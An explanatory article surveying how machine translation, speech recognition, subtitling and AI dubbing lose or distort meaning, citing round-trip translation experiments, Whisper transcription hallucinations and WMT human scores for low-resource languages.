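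Some of the wrong-language cases may not be errors. One published example is a short heading, "Small arms", followed by two dates. The requested language was Japanese, and the researchers classified the output as Chinese, but it contains only numerals and characters that the two languages share, and it is also correct Japanese. Short strings like this are hard to assign to a language, and the measured rate of wrong-language output was highest for them. The number of confirmed cases ranged from 51 for Chinese to 784 for Japanese and 1,025 for Portuguese, which models often confused with Spanish.

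Wu and colleagues report that the LLM judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of additions and on nearly all cases of the other types. These figures are of little use for estimating what the judges miss, because the linguists saw only translations that the judges had already flagged. The benchmark also has no category for lost hedges. A translation that changes "may have shortened" to "shortened" is in the right language, repeats nothing and adds no fact of the kind the judges look for, so it would probably pass as faithful.

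### A hundred round trips

Online text can be translated more than once, and each system receives only the latest version. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case, using 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. A language model translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times, with each round starting from the previous round's output. The two main models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), were small and are now old.

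After each round trip, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge to calculate FActScore against the original text, so here the score measures faithfulness to that text. The table gives the average change per round trip for the news texts.

| Language in between | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
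| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These averages are useful for comparing chains, but they can't be constant losses per trip. A loss of 0.018 on each of 100 trips would total 1.8, but the score only runs from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't explain how the changes were averaged.

Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English to preserve more, and French, German and Dutch did. They note that these languages also share the Latin alphabet with English. Vietnamese uses it too, but Mistral's score fell faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese. This result fits better with their other suggestion, that the models had seen less text in some languages during training.

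One of the Thai chains began with a news item about a lorry driver.

| Round trips | Who | What the 50,000 is | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | The value of a car, in pounds | His load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked the passing car |
| 2 | A lorry driver | The highest possible value of the car, in pounds | One slab fell off and damaged the car |
| 10 | A bus | A fine, in dollars | A large rock came loose from the bus, and cars had to swerve |
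| 50 | A bus | Compensation, in dollars | A large rock hit the bus as it changed lanes, causing an explosion |
| 100 | A small car | Compensation, in dollars | A large rock hit the car, causing an explosion |

Changes like those after two trips could appear in any single translation. "Slabs" became one slab, a car that was beyond repair became a damaged one, and the car's value became an upper limit. By the fiftieth trip, the party at fault had become the victim. The number 50,000 was still there after all 100 trips, but its meaning had changed completely, so a check that only compares numbers would have missed the change.

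FActScore can also miss lost detail, because it checks only the claims that remain in the output. Another news item reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish football associations after fans booed the national anthems. After 100 round trips through French at a high temperature, this had become sanctions against the associations over "incidents" before the match. Every claim in that version follows from the original, but it omits the fines and the booing.

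### Temperature, instructions and longer loops

The football story comes from an experiment in which Llama translated 30 news texts to and from French at five temperatures. At a temperature near zero, the score fell slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. At 1, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. The football story kept both the fines and the booing near zero. At 0.5, the associations had been "sanctioned" and the anthems "insulted". At 0.75, the anthems had been "deemed offensive", which shifts the blame from the people who booed to the songs.

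A low temperature helps limit changes over repeated round trips because it makes the model more likely to pick its most probable wording. If the model always does so, the same input always gives the same output, so once a round trip returns the text that went in, every later trip does too. Serious errors may still have entered the text before that point.

Stricter instructions also helped. Llama preserved more of the original with the most detailed of three prompts, which told it not to add, omit or modify anything, than with one that simply asked for a translation. Asking for accuracy had backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on summaries, but their prompt referred only to inaccuracies in general. A summarizer also has to decide what to omit and how to restate the rest, whereas a translator can follow the source sentence by sentence.

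When each translation step used Llama or Mistral at random, the average change through Thai was −0.035, close to the change with the weaker model alone. Through French it was −0.007, the same as with Mistral alone.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran loops through several languages before returning to English. After ten loops, the score was only 0.063 through French and Thai, and 0.054 through French, Thai, Chinese and German. They conclude that more languages speed up the loss. But the shorter loop takes three translations and the longer one takes five, so the texts had been translated 30 and 50 times. Per translation, the loops with more languages did no worse.

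The score also fell when the models repeatedly rephrased 30 English news texts, even though they were told to preserve the full meaning, so translation isn't the only cause of drift.

### A simple model of survival

Small error rates can compound over a chain of passes. If each claim has the same probability, p, of surviving each pass, passes are independent, and lost claims never return, then the expected share of claims left after n passes is pⁿ.

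| p | After 3 passes | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.98 | 94% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |

A text could plausibly go through three passes, though few go through 100. If each claim survives a pass with probability p = 0.98, an article with 20 claims keeps nearly 19 of them, on average, after three passes. The probability that all 20 survive is much lower, 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Even translation that is very good by the usual standards can therefore change at least one claim in most articles after a few passes.

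Real chains depart from this model. In the four-language loops, a score of 0.054 after ten loops would correspond to p = 0.75 per loop. At that rate, the score should have been practically zero after 100 loops. Instead, it fell quickly at first, then almost stopped falling, and was still 0.04 after 100 loops.

One likely reason is that some claims are more likely to survive a pass than others. Suppose half the claims survive each pass with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.80. The first pass would lose 10.5% of the claims, and 51% would be left after ten passes, because most of the fragile claims disappear early. If every pass lost 10.5%, only 33% would be left. An average loss measured on the first pass would therefore overstate the loss on later ones. A distorted text can also agree with the original by chance. "A car was in an accident" is still true of the lorry story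 after everything else about it has changed.

The model treats each claim separately, but errors can affect one another. Once the lorry had become a bus, which doesn't normally carry slabs, a system translating the new version might well have changed the load to fit. By the tenth trip, the slabs had become a rock. A human editor who saw only that version could not have known that the vehicle was the first mistake.

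### Drift toward preferred forms

The survival model also treats change as random loss, but a language model tends to push texts in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this by passing 20 texts of different kinds along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model rephrased the text it received, continued it, or wrote something inspired by it. They repeated every chain five times with each of six models and tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

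For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text closer to the same value, L = I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.4 for length, the attractor is 500 characters and its strength is 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, while a text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452.

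The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, which is the task most like translation. It was stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and toxic texts quickly became harmless. The direction of the pull also varied by model. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

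The result of one pass was often a poor predictor of the result after many. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one step but changed greatly over a whole chain. When the models were asked to write something inspired by the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic after nine.

Perez and colleagues didn't measure whether claims survived or how certain they sounded. But their method would be well suited to studying hedges, because models that favour confident wording would strengthen claims at every step, and cautious texts would gradually come to sound like confident ones. Belem and colleagues found that models raise certainty more often than they lower it, which makes this drift plausible for paraphrases. Testing it for translation would require a chain experiment that scores certainty after each pass.

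### Chains with newer models

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) followed single sentences instead of whole texts and counted how many different versions appeared. When the models always picked the most probable token, most chains soon settled into one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the story "commences" with a prologue and then that the narrative "begins" with one. Llama's versions were almost as stable as Qwen's, but the "we" disappeared on the first pass and did not return.

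With some randomness, chains could keep changing for hundreds of steps. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different versions of a sentence in 50 steps, depending on the collection. After 450 steps, at least two thirds of its chains were still producing new sentences. Google Translate, which gives nearly the same output for the same input, produced far fewer versions in repeated round trips.

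The newest model in these experiments is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which took turns with GPT-4o-mini at rephrasing sentences. Those chains also produced many versions, though some sentences recurred. The number of versions doesn't measure how much meaning the sentences lost, because a version counts as new whether "begin" became "start" or "lorry" became "bus".

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measures accuracy with recent models, but only for a single round trip and without translation between languages. One model writes out a nested, tree-structured expression as text, and another tries to reconstruct the expression from that text. GPT-5 reconstructed the expression correctly 95.7% of the time from text written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.3% from text written by GPT-5, and 24.4% from text written by Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model.

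If the same gap exists for news articles, chains of leading models would lose claims far more slowly than Llama and Mistral did, but they would still lose some. A constant success rate of 95.7% per round trip would compound to 64% over ten round trips.

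## Speech, subtitles and dubbed voices

Most dubbing systems chain several models together, usually one each for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. In this design, called a cascade, each model receives only the previous one's output, so the translation model works from a transcript alone. A direct system uses a single network to turn speech in one language into speech in another, though many of these networks also produce the translated text as an intermediate step.

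Suppose a presenter says, "Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers", stressing "may", and a guest interrupts with "in 212 adults". The two designs can lose the same details in different ways.

| What goes missing | In a cascade | In a direct system |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge | The recognizer writes "has shortened" for a mumbled "may have shortened", and the translator faithfully translates the wrong sentence | The network leaves out "may", and there may be no transcript to show why |
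| The change of speaker | A transcript without speaker labels joins the two remarks, and one synthetic voice reads both | Both voices are in the input, but the output may use only one |
| The stress on "may" | An ordinary transcript doesn't record it | The stress is in the input, but the network may ignore it |

The direct system hasn't been more accurate in practice, although in principle it has more information to work with. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems that translate speech into written text, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, on 16 benchmarks. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but two language models that accept audio directly, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in some cases. The type of recording affected scores more than the system's design did. One cascade, made of the recognizer Whisper and the language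 model Aya, scored 93.2 on clearly read English sentences but 66.2 on YouTube clips, and Qwen3-Omni's scores were almost the same (94.4 and 66.3). The YouTube passages were also longer, so background noise is probably not the only reason for the lower scores.

### Words that nobody said

A speech recognizer can add claims before translation starts. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. After one speaker mentioned being cared for by three men, the transcript continued with invented details and ended, "So I was able to command the inmates." Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful,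 for example because they described violence or made up a relationship or an illness.

The researchers found invented text by transcribing each segment twice and looking for differences. They would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings. Whisper invented more text for people who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

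Whisper writes its transcript with a language model that takes the audio into account. When there is no speech, the model still tends to produce likely text, such as "Thank you for watching". In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the large-v3 version on clips without speech, and it produced text for 26 of 42 silent clips (61.9%) and 97% of 600 music clips. The rate depends heavily on the clips. In an earlier experiment cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the same version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Newer recognizers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

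Standard test sets miss many of the invented and repeated words in AI transcripts because their makers trim the recordings to speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for two obvious failures: words where a speech detector found no speech, and the same token six or more times in a row. These turned up in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which uses uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, where the podcasts and YouTube videos had been trimmed to speech. Videos that people want dubbed are often more like AudioSet because they include title music and pauses.

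Training a speech recognizer to output no text when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. A version of Whisper tuned for Malay, partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic speech containing phrases such as "thank you for watching" to the training data. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a separate set of real recordings without voices.

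Recognizers also invent text when people are talking. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators checked seven recognizers on 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. They found invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips, depending on the recognizer. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose the clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. On average, ten stock phrases accounted for 55% of a recognizer's inventions, and the most common included "you", "thank you" and "okay". An invented "okay" after an analyst's question can pass for agreement. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe even for the recognizers whose errors were mostly minor.

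### Stress, sarcasm and hesitation

A speaker can change what a claim implies by stressing different words. Stressing "may" in the fever sentence casts doubt on the result, while stressing "researchers" hints that somebody else disagrees. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested whether stress survives translation. Six bilingual listeners read 20 English sentences with the stressed words highlighted, heard the originals and then heard the Chinese versions. For each Chinese version, they judged only whether the stress was on the corresponding word.

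| System | Stress preserved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a separate synthesizer | 17% |
| StressTransfer with the same synthesizer | 17% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 25% |
| Song and colleagues' system | 78% |

The successful system is a cascade. Its translation model marks the stressed words in the Chinese text, and Song and colleagues trained the synthesizer on 1,883 recordings by two speakers to follow the marks. StressTransfer supplied the same kind of marks, so most of the improvement came from the synthesizer. The system's wording scored lower than the Gemini pipeline's, however, with a BLEU score of 47 against 54. The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 sentences, but the gap between 25% and 78% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

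Giving a translation model the audio as well as the transcript helps only a little when the transcript is wrong. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first transcribes the speech and then translates using both the audio and the transcript. They replaced parts of the transcript with unrelated words, so that "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". The audio still had the right words, but the translations got worse almost as fast as when the model had only the transcript.

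They also used pairs of recordings with the same words but different delivery, which call for different translations. The model got both right in 16.6% of pairs, compared with 15.3% when it had only the transcript. The transcript seldom reveals the difference, so 15.3% is roughly what luck and tied scores produce. Training on deliberately damaged transcripts raised the result only to 17.7%.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that in three audio-language models, simple classifiers could still read intonation and emotion from the numbers passed to the language model. In those models, at least, the information reaches the language model, which does the translating but makes little use of it.

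Automatic metrics don't detect when a translation loses meaning conveyed by the speaker's delivery. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 15,972 pairs of translations in which only the delivery shows which translation is right. A metric that uses a transcript scores the same translation higher whatever the delivery, so it is right exactly half the time. BLASER, which receives the audio, was right about 51% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni, prompted as a judge and given the audio, was right 28% to 33% of the time. The calculation counts ties as wrong, which probably explains the scores below 50%, but a tie also fails to identify the right translation.

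There is even less evidence on sarcasm, and how often dubbing preserves it is unknown. A presenter who says "Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers" in a mocking tone is dismissing the result, but a dub in a neutral tone would present it as a sincere report. Researchers have mostly tested whether models recognize sarcasm within one language. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) notes that there is almost no work across languages, and that models tend to neglect the audio when they also have the text.

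Hesitation can convey doubt. "The drug, um, may have, well, shortened fevers" sounds less sure than the same sentence spoken fluently. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) uses ratings from people and GPT-5.2 to measure whether translations in eight languages keep such hesitations. It treats them as style and scores meaning separately. This works for filler words that only give the speaker time to think, but a pause before "yes" may be the only sign of doubt in an answer, so removing it can change the meaning.

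### Making the words fit

A written translation can run longer than its source, but a dubbed line has to start and stop roughly when the speaker does, and on close-ups it should also match the lips. If the translation is too long, the system must speed up the voice or cut words. A phrase like "researchers said" is easy to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without it.

Good timing doesn't always require cutting words. *X-Dubbing* (2026) measures how well pauses line up by dividing the time when both voices pause by the time when either does. A cascade scored 0.129, and a new system that takes the original pauses and lip movements into account scored 0.551. The new system's BLEU score, calculated on a transcript of the dubbed speech, was no worse (42.3 against the cascade's 41.9). A few missing hedges would hardly lower a BLEU score, though, so this shows only that the system didn't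 shorten its translations drastically.

Subtitles have to leave viewers time to read. IWSLT's *Subtitling track* (2026), an annual contest in automatic subtitling, lists the usual constraints as reading speed, synchrony with the voices, the number of lines and the characters per line. Suppose viewers can read 15 characters a second and the presenter takes 3.5 seconds to say the fever sentence. The subtitle can then have at most 52 characters, but the sentence has 66.

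| Shortened subtitle | Characters | What viewers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults. | 49 | Who said it |
| Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers. | 52 | How many people it concerns |
| Researchers said the drug cut fevers in 212 adults. | 51 | The doubt |
| Researchers: drug may have cut fevers in 212 adults. | 52 | Some precision, since "cut" is vaguer than "shortened" |

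All four fit within the limit, so a system has to choose but can avoid a serious error. Whether it chooses well depends on what its developers reward.

WMT added a subtitle task in 2026. Entrants translated Chinese video subtitles into English, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan, using models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They could use plot summaries, character lists and glossaries. Translations had to be short enough for the screen and match the original timing, and the organizers, from Tencent, planned both automatic and human evaluation. The task description has no rule for whether an omission that saves space is an error, so a subtitle that drops "researchers said" could score as well as one that drops a filler phrase like "you know".

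A live system must also start translating before the sentence is over. In German, the word for "not" can come last, as in *Das Medikament verkürzte das Fieber nicht* ("The drug did not shorten the fever"). A system that stays three words behind the speaker has already said "The drug shortened" when *nicht* arrives. Live captions can replace the wrong words, but a spoken translation has to be corrected aloud. If the system waits longer, it may have to leave something out to catch up. It could also open with a vague phrase such as "As for the drug and fevers", as a human interpreter might, which preserves the meaning but paraphrases the speaker.

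### How listeners rate AI dubbing

People still prefer human dubbing for drama, but not for everything. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of the target language compared four systems on clips of up to 30 seconds, with three people rating each clip.

Listeners preferred the human soundtrack for all 50 emotional television clips in English and Japanese. For European Parliament podcasts translated into English, they preferred a cascade as often as the human version (50% each). For podcasts translated from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian, they preferred the human version for 89% of the clips. Conversations between doctors and patients in English and Chinese had no human version, and listeners preferred the cascade with a separate translation model 70% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, a direct system, came second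 with 17%.

These results don't apply to live interpreting, because the systems received complete recordings. The clips were also too short to show whether errors build up over an hour. The raters agreed closely about which medical translations they would trust, but none of the study's 46 automatic measures reliably predicted that trust. One common measure of how natural a voice sounds gave higher scores to the dubs that listeners thought had lost the most emotion, with a correlation of −0.90 across only a handful of systems. A clean recording can apparently score well even if the voice is flat.

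Evaluators also need to judge translations against the original recording, because a transcript can contain errors. In the spoken part of its main 2026 task, WMT gave the systems the original video and a machine transcript that contained errors, and planned for human annotators to work from the video alone. If the transcript has "has shortened" where the speaker said "may have shortened", a translation that follows the transcript is wrong when judged against the video, but would pass if compared with the transcript.

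### Words in the speaker's own voice

When a broadcaster lays an interpreter's voice over an interview, viewers can hear that somebody else chose the words. A cloned voice removes that cue, and matching the speaker's lips to the new words removes another. If a researcher says in German, "I think the drug may have shortened fevers", and the English dub is "The drug shortened fevers", English-speaking viewers hear her state a firm finding in what sounds like her own voice, with no "she said" to show that her words are being reported.

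Dubbing turns speech recognition errors into first-person statements in the same way. A reader of the transcript in Koenecke and colleagues' example might suspect that the line about commanding inmates was a transcription error, but viewers of a dubbed video would hear the speaker say it.

Developers usually measure a clone by converting the original and synthetic voices into lists of numbers, or vectors, a and b, and calculating their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The score is meant to compare how the voices sound, so a system can improve its score while its mistranslations become more convincing. In *Kraken* (2026), three professional annotators rated how well the voice matched the speaker in 25 clips dubbed from Japanese into English. The new system scored 2.82 out of 5, but the original clips scored only 3.52, so current clones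 are still imperfect but the remaining gap is fairly small.

When YouTube expanded auto-dubbing in December 2024, it said that it would label the videos "auto-dubbed" and let viewers switch to the original audio. The label shows that software produced the voice, but not where the dub changed the meaning, for example by dropping a "may". The original audio helps only viewers who understand it. Creators can listen to a dub and remove it, but many don't speak the languages they would have to check. People who appear in someone else's video have even less control, because only the channel's owner can remove a dub, and they may never learn how it translated their words.

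## Languages with little training data

Most published experiments on translation use English, German, Chinese and other languages with a lot of text online. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing AI systems, even if it has many speakers. Translation into and out of these languages is usually worse. In Mohamed and colleagues' repeated translations, for example, Llama lost claims about four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French.

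### Why errors are more common

A translation system learns most directly from parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. French and English have hundreds of millions of such pairs. For many smaller languages, the parallel text consists of a Bible, some government documents and little else. Those sources contain "shepherd" far more often than "ibuprofen", so a system trained on them has little basis for translating the medical word.

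Developers supplement scarce training data with text collected automatically from the web, much of which is unusable. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) checked samples from 205 single-language collections and found that at least 15 contained no usable text. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translations make up a large share of the web text in lower-resource languages.

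Some developers now deliberately produce machine-translated training text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of such text in 36 languages, on the scale of a trillion tokens. Human raters compared several translation systems for the project and gave Czech and Finnish the lowest scores for every system. They mainly judged fluency and took off points for obvious failures such as repeated or missing text, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the translations kept the hedges in the original.

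Tokenizers add to the problem. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary built from character sequences common in its training text. "Fever" is usually one token, but a word in a rare language or script may break into letters or even bytes, the units computers use to store characters. The Hindi word for fever, बुखार, is 15 bytes long. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

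Bad splits can also obscure meaning in languages that build long words from endings. In Turkish, *kısaltmış* means "apparently shortened" and *kısaltmamış* means "apparently did not shorten". A tokenizer that divides the second word into *kısal*, *tma* and *mış* doesn't give the negative ending *ma* its own token. A model can learn to handle such splits with enough examples. Turkish text can provide them, but text in a smaller language with similar grammar may not.

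Many systems also route translations through English. A service with few Turkish–Kazakh sentence pairs may translate the Turkish into English and then the English into Kazakh. Distinctions that the English doesn't express can be lost. If the Turkish *görmüş* ("apparently saw") becomes plain "saw", nothing in the English indicates which Kazakh ending to use. Similarly, the respectful Hindi *āp* becomes "you" in English, which may then become the familiar *tū* in Marathi.

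Language models may take a similar route through English internally. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the middle layers of Llama 2 often assigned a higher probability to the English version of a word, before the last layers shifted to the requested language.

Errors in languages with little training data are hard to measure. Learned metrics such as COMET-22 depend on human scores, which exist for a few dozen languages at most. WMT did not trust its usual metrics for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, or Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Its 2025 automatic ranking for these two languages used only chrF++, which counts the characters and words that a translation shares with a reference translation.

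Garland and Berger wanted to tune their LLM judge for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages from WMT's training data, assumed that half were correct, and damaged the rest with random words, omissions, punctuation errors and bits of untranslated English. They acknowledge that this is far from a real test set. A judge could do well on it and still miss small changes in meaning, such as a dropped "may".

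Human judges can be hard to find too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) recruited seven evaluators for Fongbe, a language of Benin. On average, they rated their speaking at 4.57 out of 5 but their reading at only 3.0 and writing at 2.0, because few schools teach written Fongbe. The final analysis used three evaluators per language.

### What goes wrong

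When a language has little training data, a translation system can produce fluent text that has no basis in the source. In 2018, Motherboard reported that people who typed "dog" repeatedly into Google Translate, with Māori as the source language, got an English warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Researchers suspected that the system had learned Māori partly from religious texts, which would explain why it produced similar English when it had no real sentence to translate.

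Names are vulnerable to mistranslation because a system's training data in the language may not include them. In January 2020, Facebook translated the Burmese spelling of Chinese president Xi Jinping's name as "Mr Shithole". The company said that the translation was a guess because its Burmese data did not include his name.

A mistranslation can also make a harmless message look like a threat. In 2017, *Haaretz* reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post in which he wrote "good morning" in Arabic beside a photo of himself with a bulldozer. Facebook had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after a few hours.

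Translation systems sometimes leave part of a text in English, which omits that content for a reader who knows no English. Kocmi reports that several models in WMT's 2025 contest, especially the small CommandR7B and EuroLLM-9B, copied long stretches of the source instead of translating them. At least one automatic metric, CometKiwi-XL, penalizes such copying. In an experiment, it gave human translations an average of 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source 0.23. When the first half of a translation was copied English, the score was 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for leaving that half out.

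The same kind of metric is much worse at detecting output in a related or neighbouring language. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate 3,277 documents from WMT's 2026 contest and automatically kept the version of each that two metrics scored highest. A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, but nine of these were false alarms in which it misidentified Indonesian as Malay.

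| Requested language | Documents | In the wrong language | What the software chose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian (50), Russian (13) |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Mostly Russian (51) |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Mostly Russian (13) |

When a translation comes out in the wrong language, the substitute is a language of the same region with far more training data. Russian, for example, replaces Kazakh and Armenian, though neither is closely related to it and Armenian uses a different alphabet. The metrics compare meaning and reward fluency but don't account for which language the user requested, so a good Russian translation scores higher than a slightly awkward Kazakh one.

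Translation systems can also lose dialects. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from Tencent, came first in WMT's 2025 automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. If the system wrote Modern Standard Arabic, which educated Egyptians can read, the annotators were mainly penalizing it for using the wrong variety, even though a score that low is supposed to mean that almost no meaning survived.

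### How people scored translations at WMT

The table gives average Error Span Annotation (ESA) scores, out of 100, for translation from English into several languages in WMT's 2025 contest. Claude 4 is included because annotators scored it in all of these languages and it rarely won, so it shows roughly how a strong general model performed that year.

| Into | Human translation | Best system | Claude 4 | Agreement between annotators |
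|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 0.85 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 | 0.64 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 0.96 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 0.17 |

The best system was GPT-4.1 for Egyptian Arabic and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the others. Across the contest's languages, the best system's score was highest for Bhojpuri and lowest for Maasai, a gap of 85 points. Kocmi calls the Maasai translations "largely unusable" and notes that systems often wrote Swahili instead.

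But the human translation into Maasai scored no better than Gemini's. Either the human translation was very poor, or the annotators rejected almost everything. Their scores for the same texts barely correlated (0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One possible explanation is that, like the Fongbe evaluators, they speak the language well but seldom read it. The result is good evidence that nobody has shown machine translation into Maasai to be usable, but it doesn't measure how bad the translations are.

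Different annotators score different languages, so Kocmi warns against comparing the scores directly. It is safer to compare each system with the human translation into the same language. The best system scored 2 points above the human translation for Bhojpuri and 10 points below it for Icelandic. The choice of system also matters more in smaller languages. Claude 4 scored about 5 points below the best system for Ukrainian, 26 below for Estonian and 30 below for Icelandic.

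Bhojpuri's high score is surprising because WMT treats the language as low-resource. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably helps. Even so, Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was among the best systems for Ukrainian and Serbian, scored 1.7 for Bhojpuri.

A low score can exaggerate the loss of meaning, as it did for some Serbian translations at WMT. Serbian readers switch easily between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. WMT asked for Cyrillic, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote 99.7% of its words in Latin letters, and three other systems did much the same. Some annotators marked every word in such passages as an error while others barely penalized the alphabet, so scores ranged from 10 to 90. A later check suggested that two of the four systems had translated better than their scores implied.

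For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) added Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, along with three much smaller languages: Ligurian and Ladin, both from Italy, and Northern Sámi. Kanojia and colleagues analysed the human scores for 16 of the contest's language pairs, leaving out the three smallest languages. They report the gap between their own entry's scores and the average of six strong systems on the same passages. Adding that gap to their entry's scores gives approximate scores for the six, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

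| From English into | Documents | Average of six strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 198 | 88.5 |
| Ukrainian | 198 | 84.6 |
| Icelandic | 192 | 82.5 |
| Armenian | 198 | 82.2 |
| Kazakh | 181 | 81.5 |
| Estonian | 172 | 80.3 |
| Belarusian | 136 | 76.5 |
| German | 68 | 69.0 |

Japanese scored highest of the 16 language pairs, about 20 points above German, the lowest. German has more training data than almost any other language, so its low score must reflect strict annotators or difficult passages. Kazakh, Armenian and Icelandic scored close to Ukrainian. The best systems apparently now translate languages with a few million speakers and a written tradition about as well as many of the others tested. Belarusian is an exception, and the results don't cover languages as small as Ladin.

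*North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, an older test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the top systems and much easier than the 2026 test.

### Fact-checking in Romanian and Greek

Translating a text into English may help a small model that can't use it in the original language, even if the translation loses something. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, 190 in each of four languages. Each claim came with the fact-checkers' article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. The models had to label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or having conflicting evidence. Shah then had GPT-4o-mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English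 and repeated the tests.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
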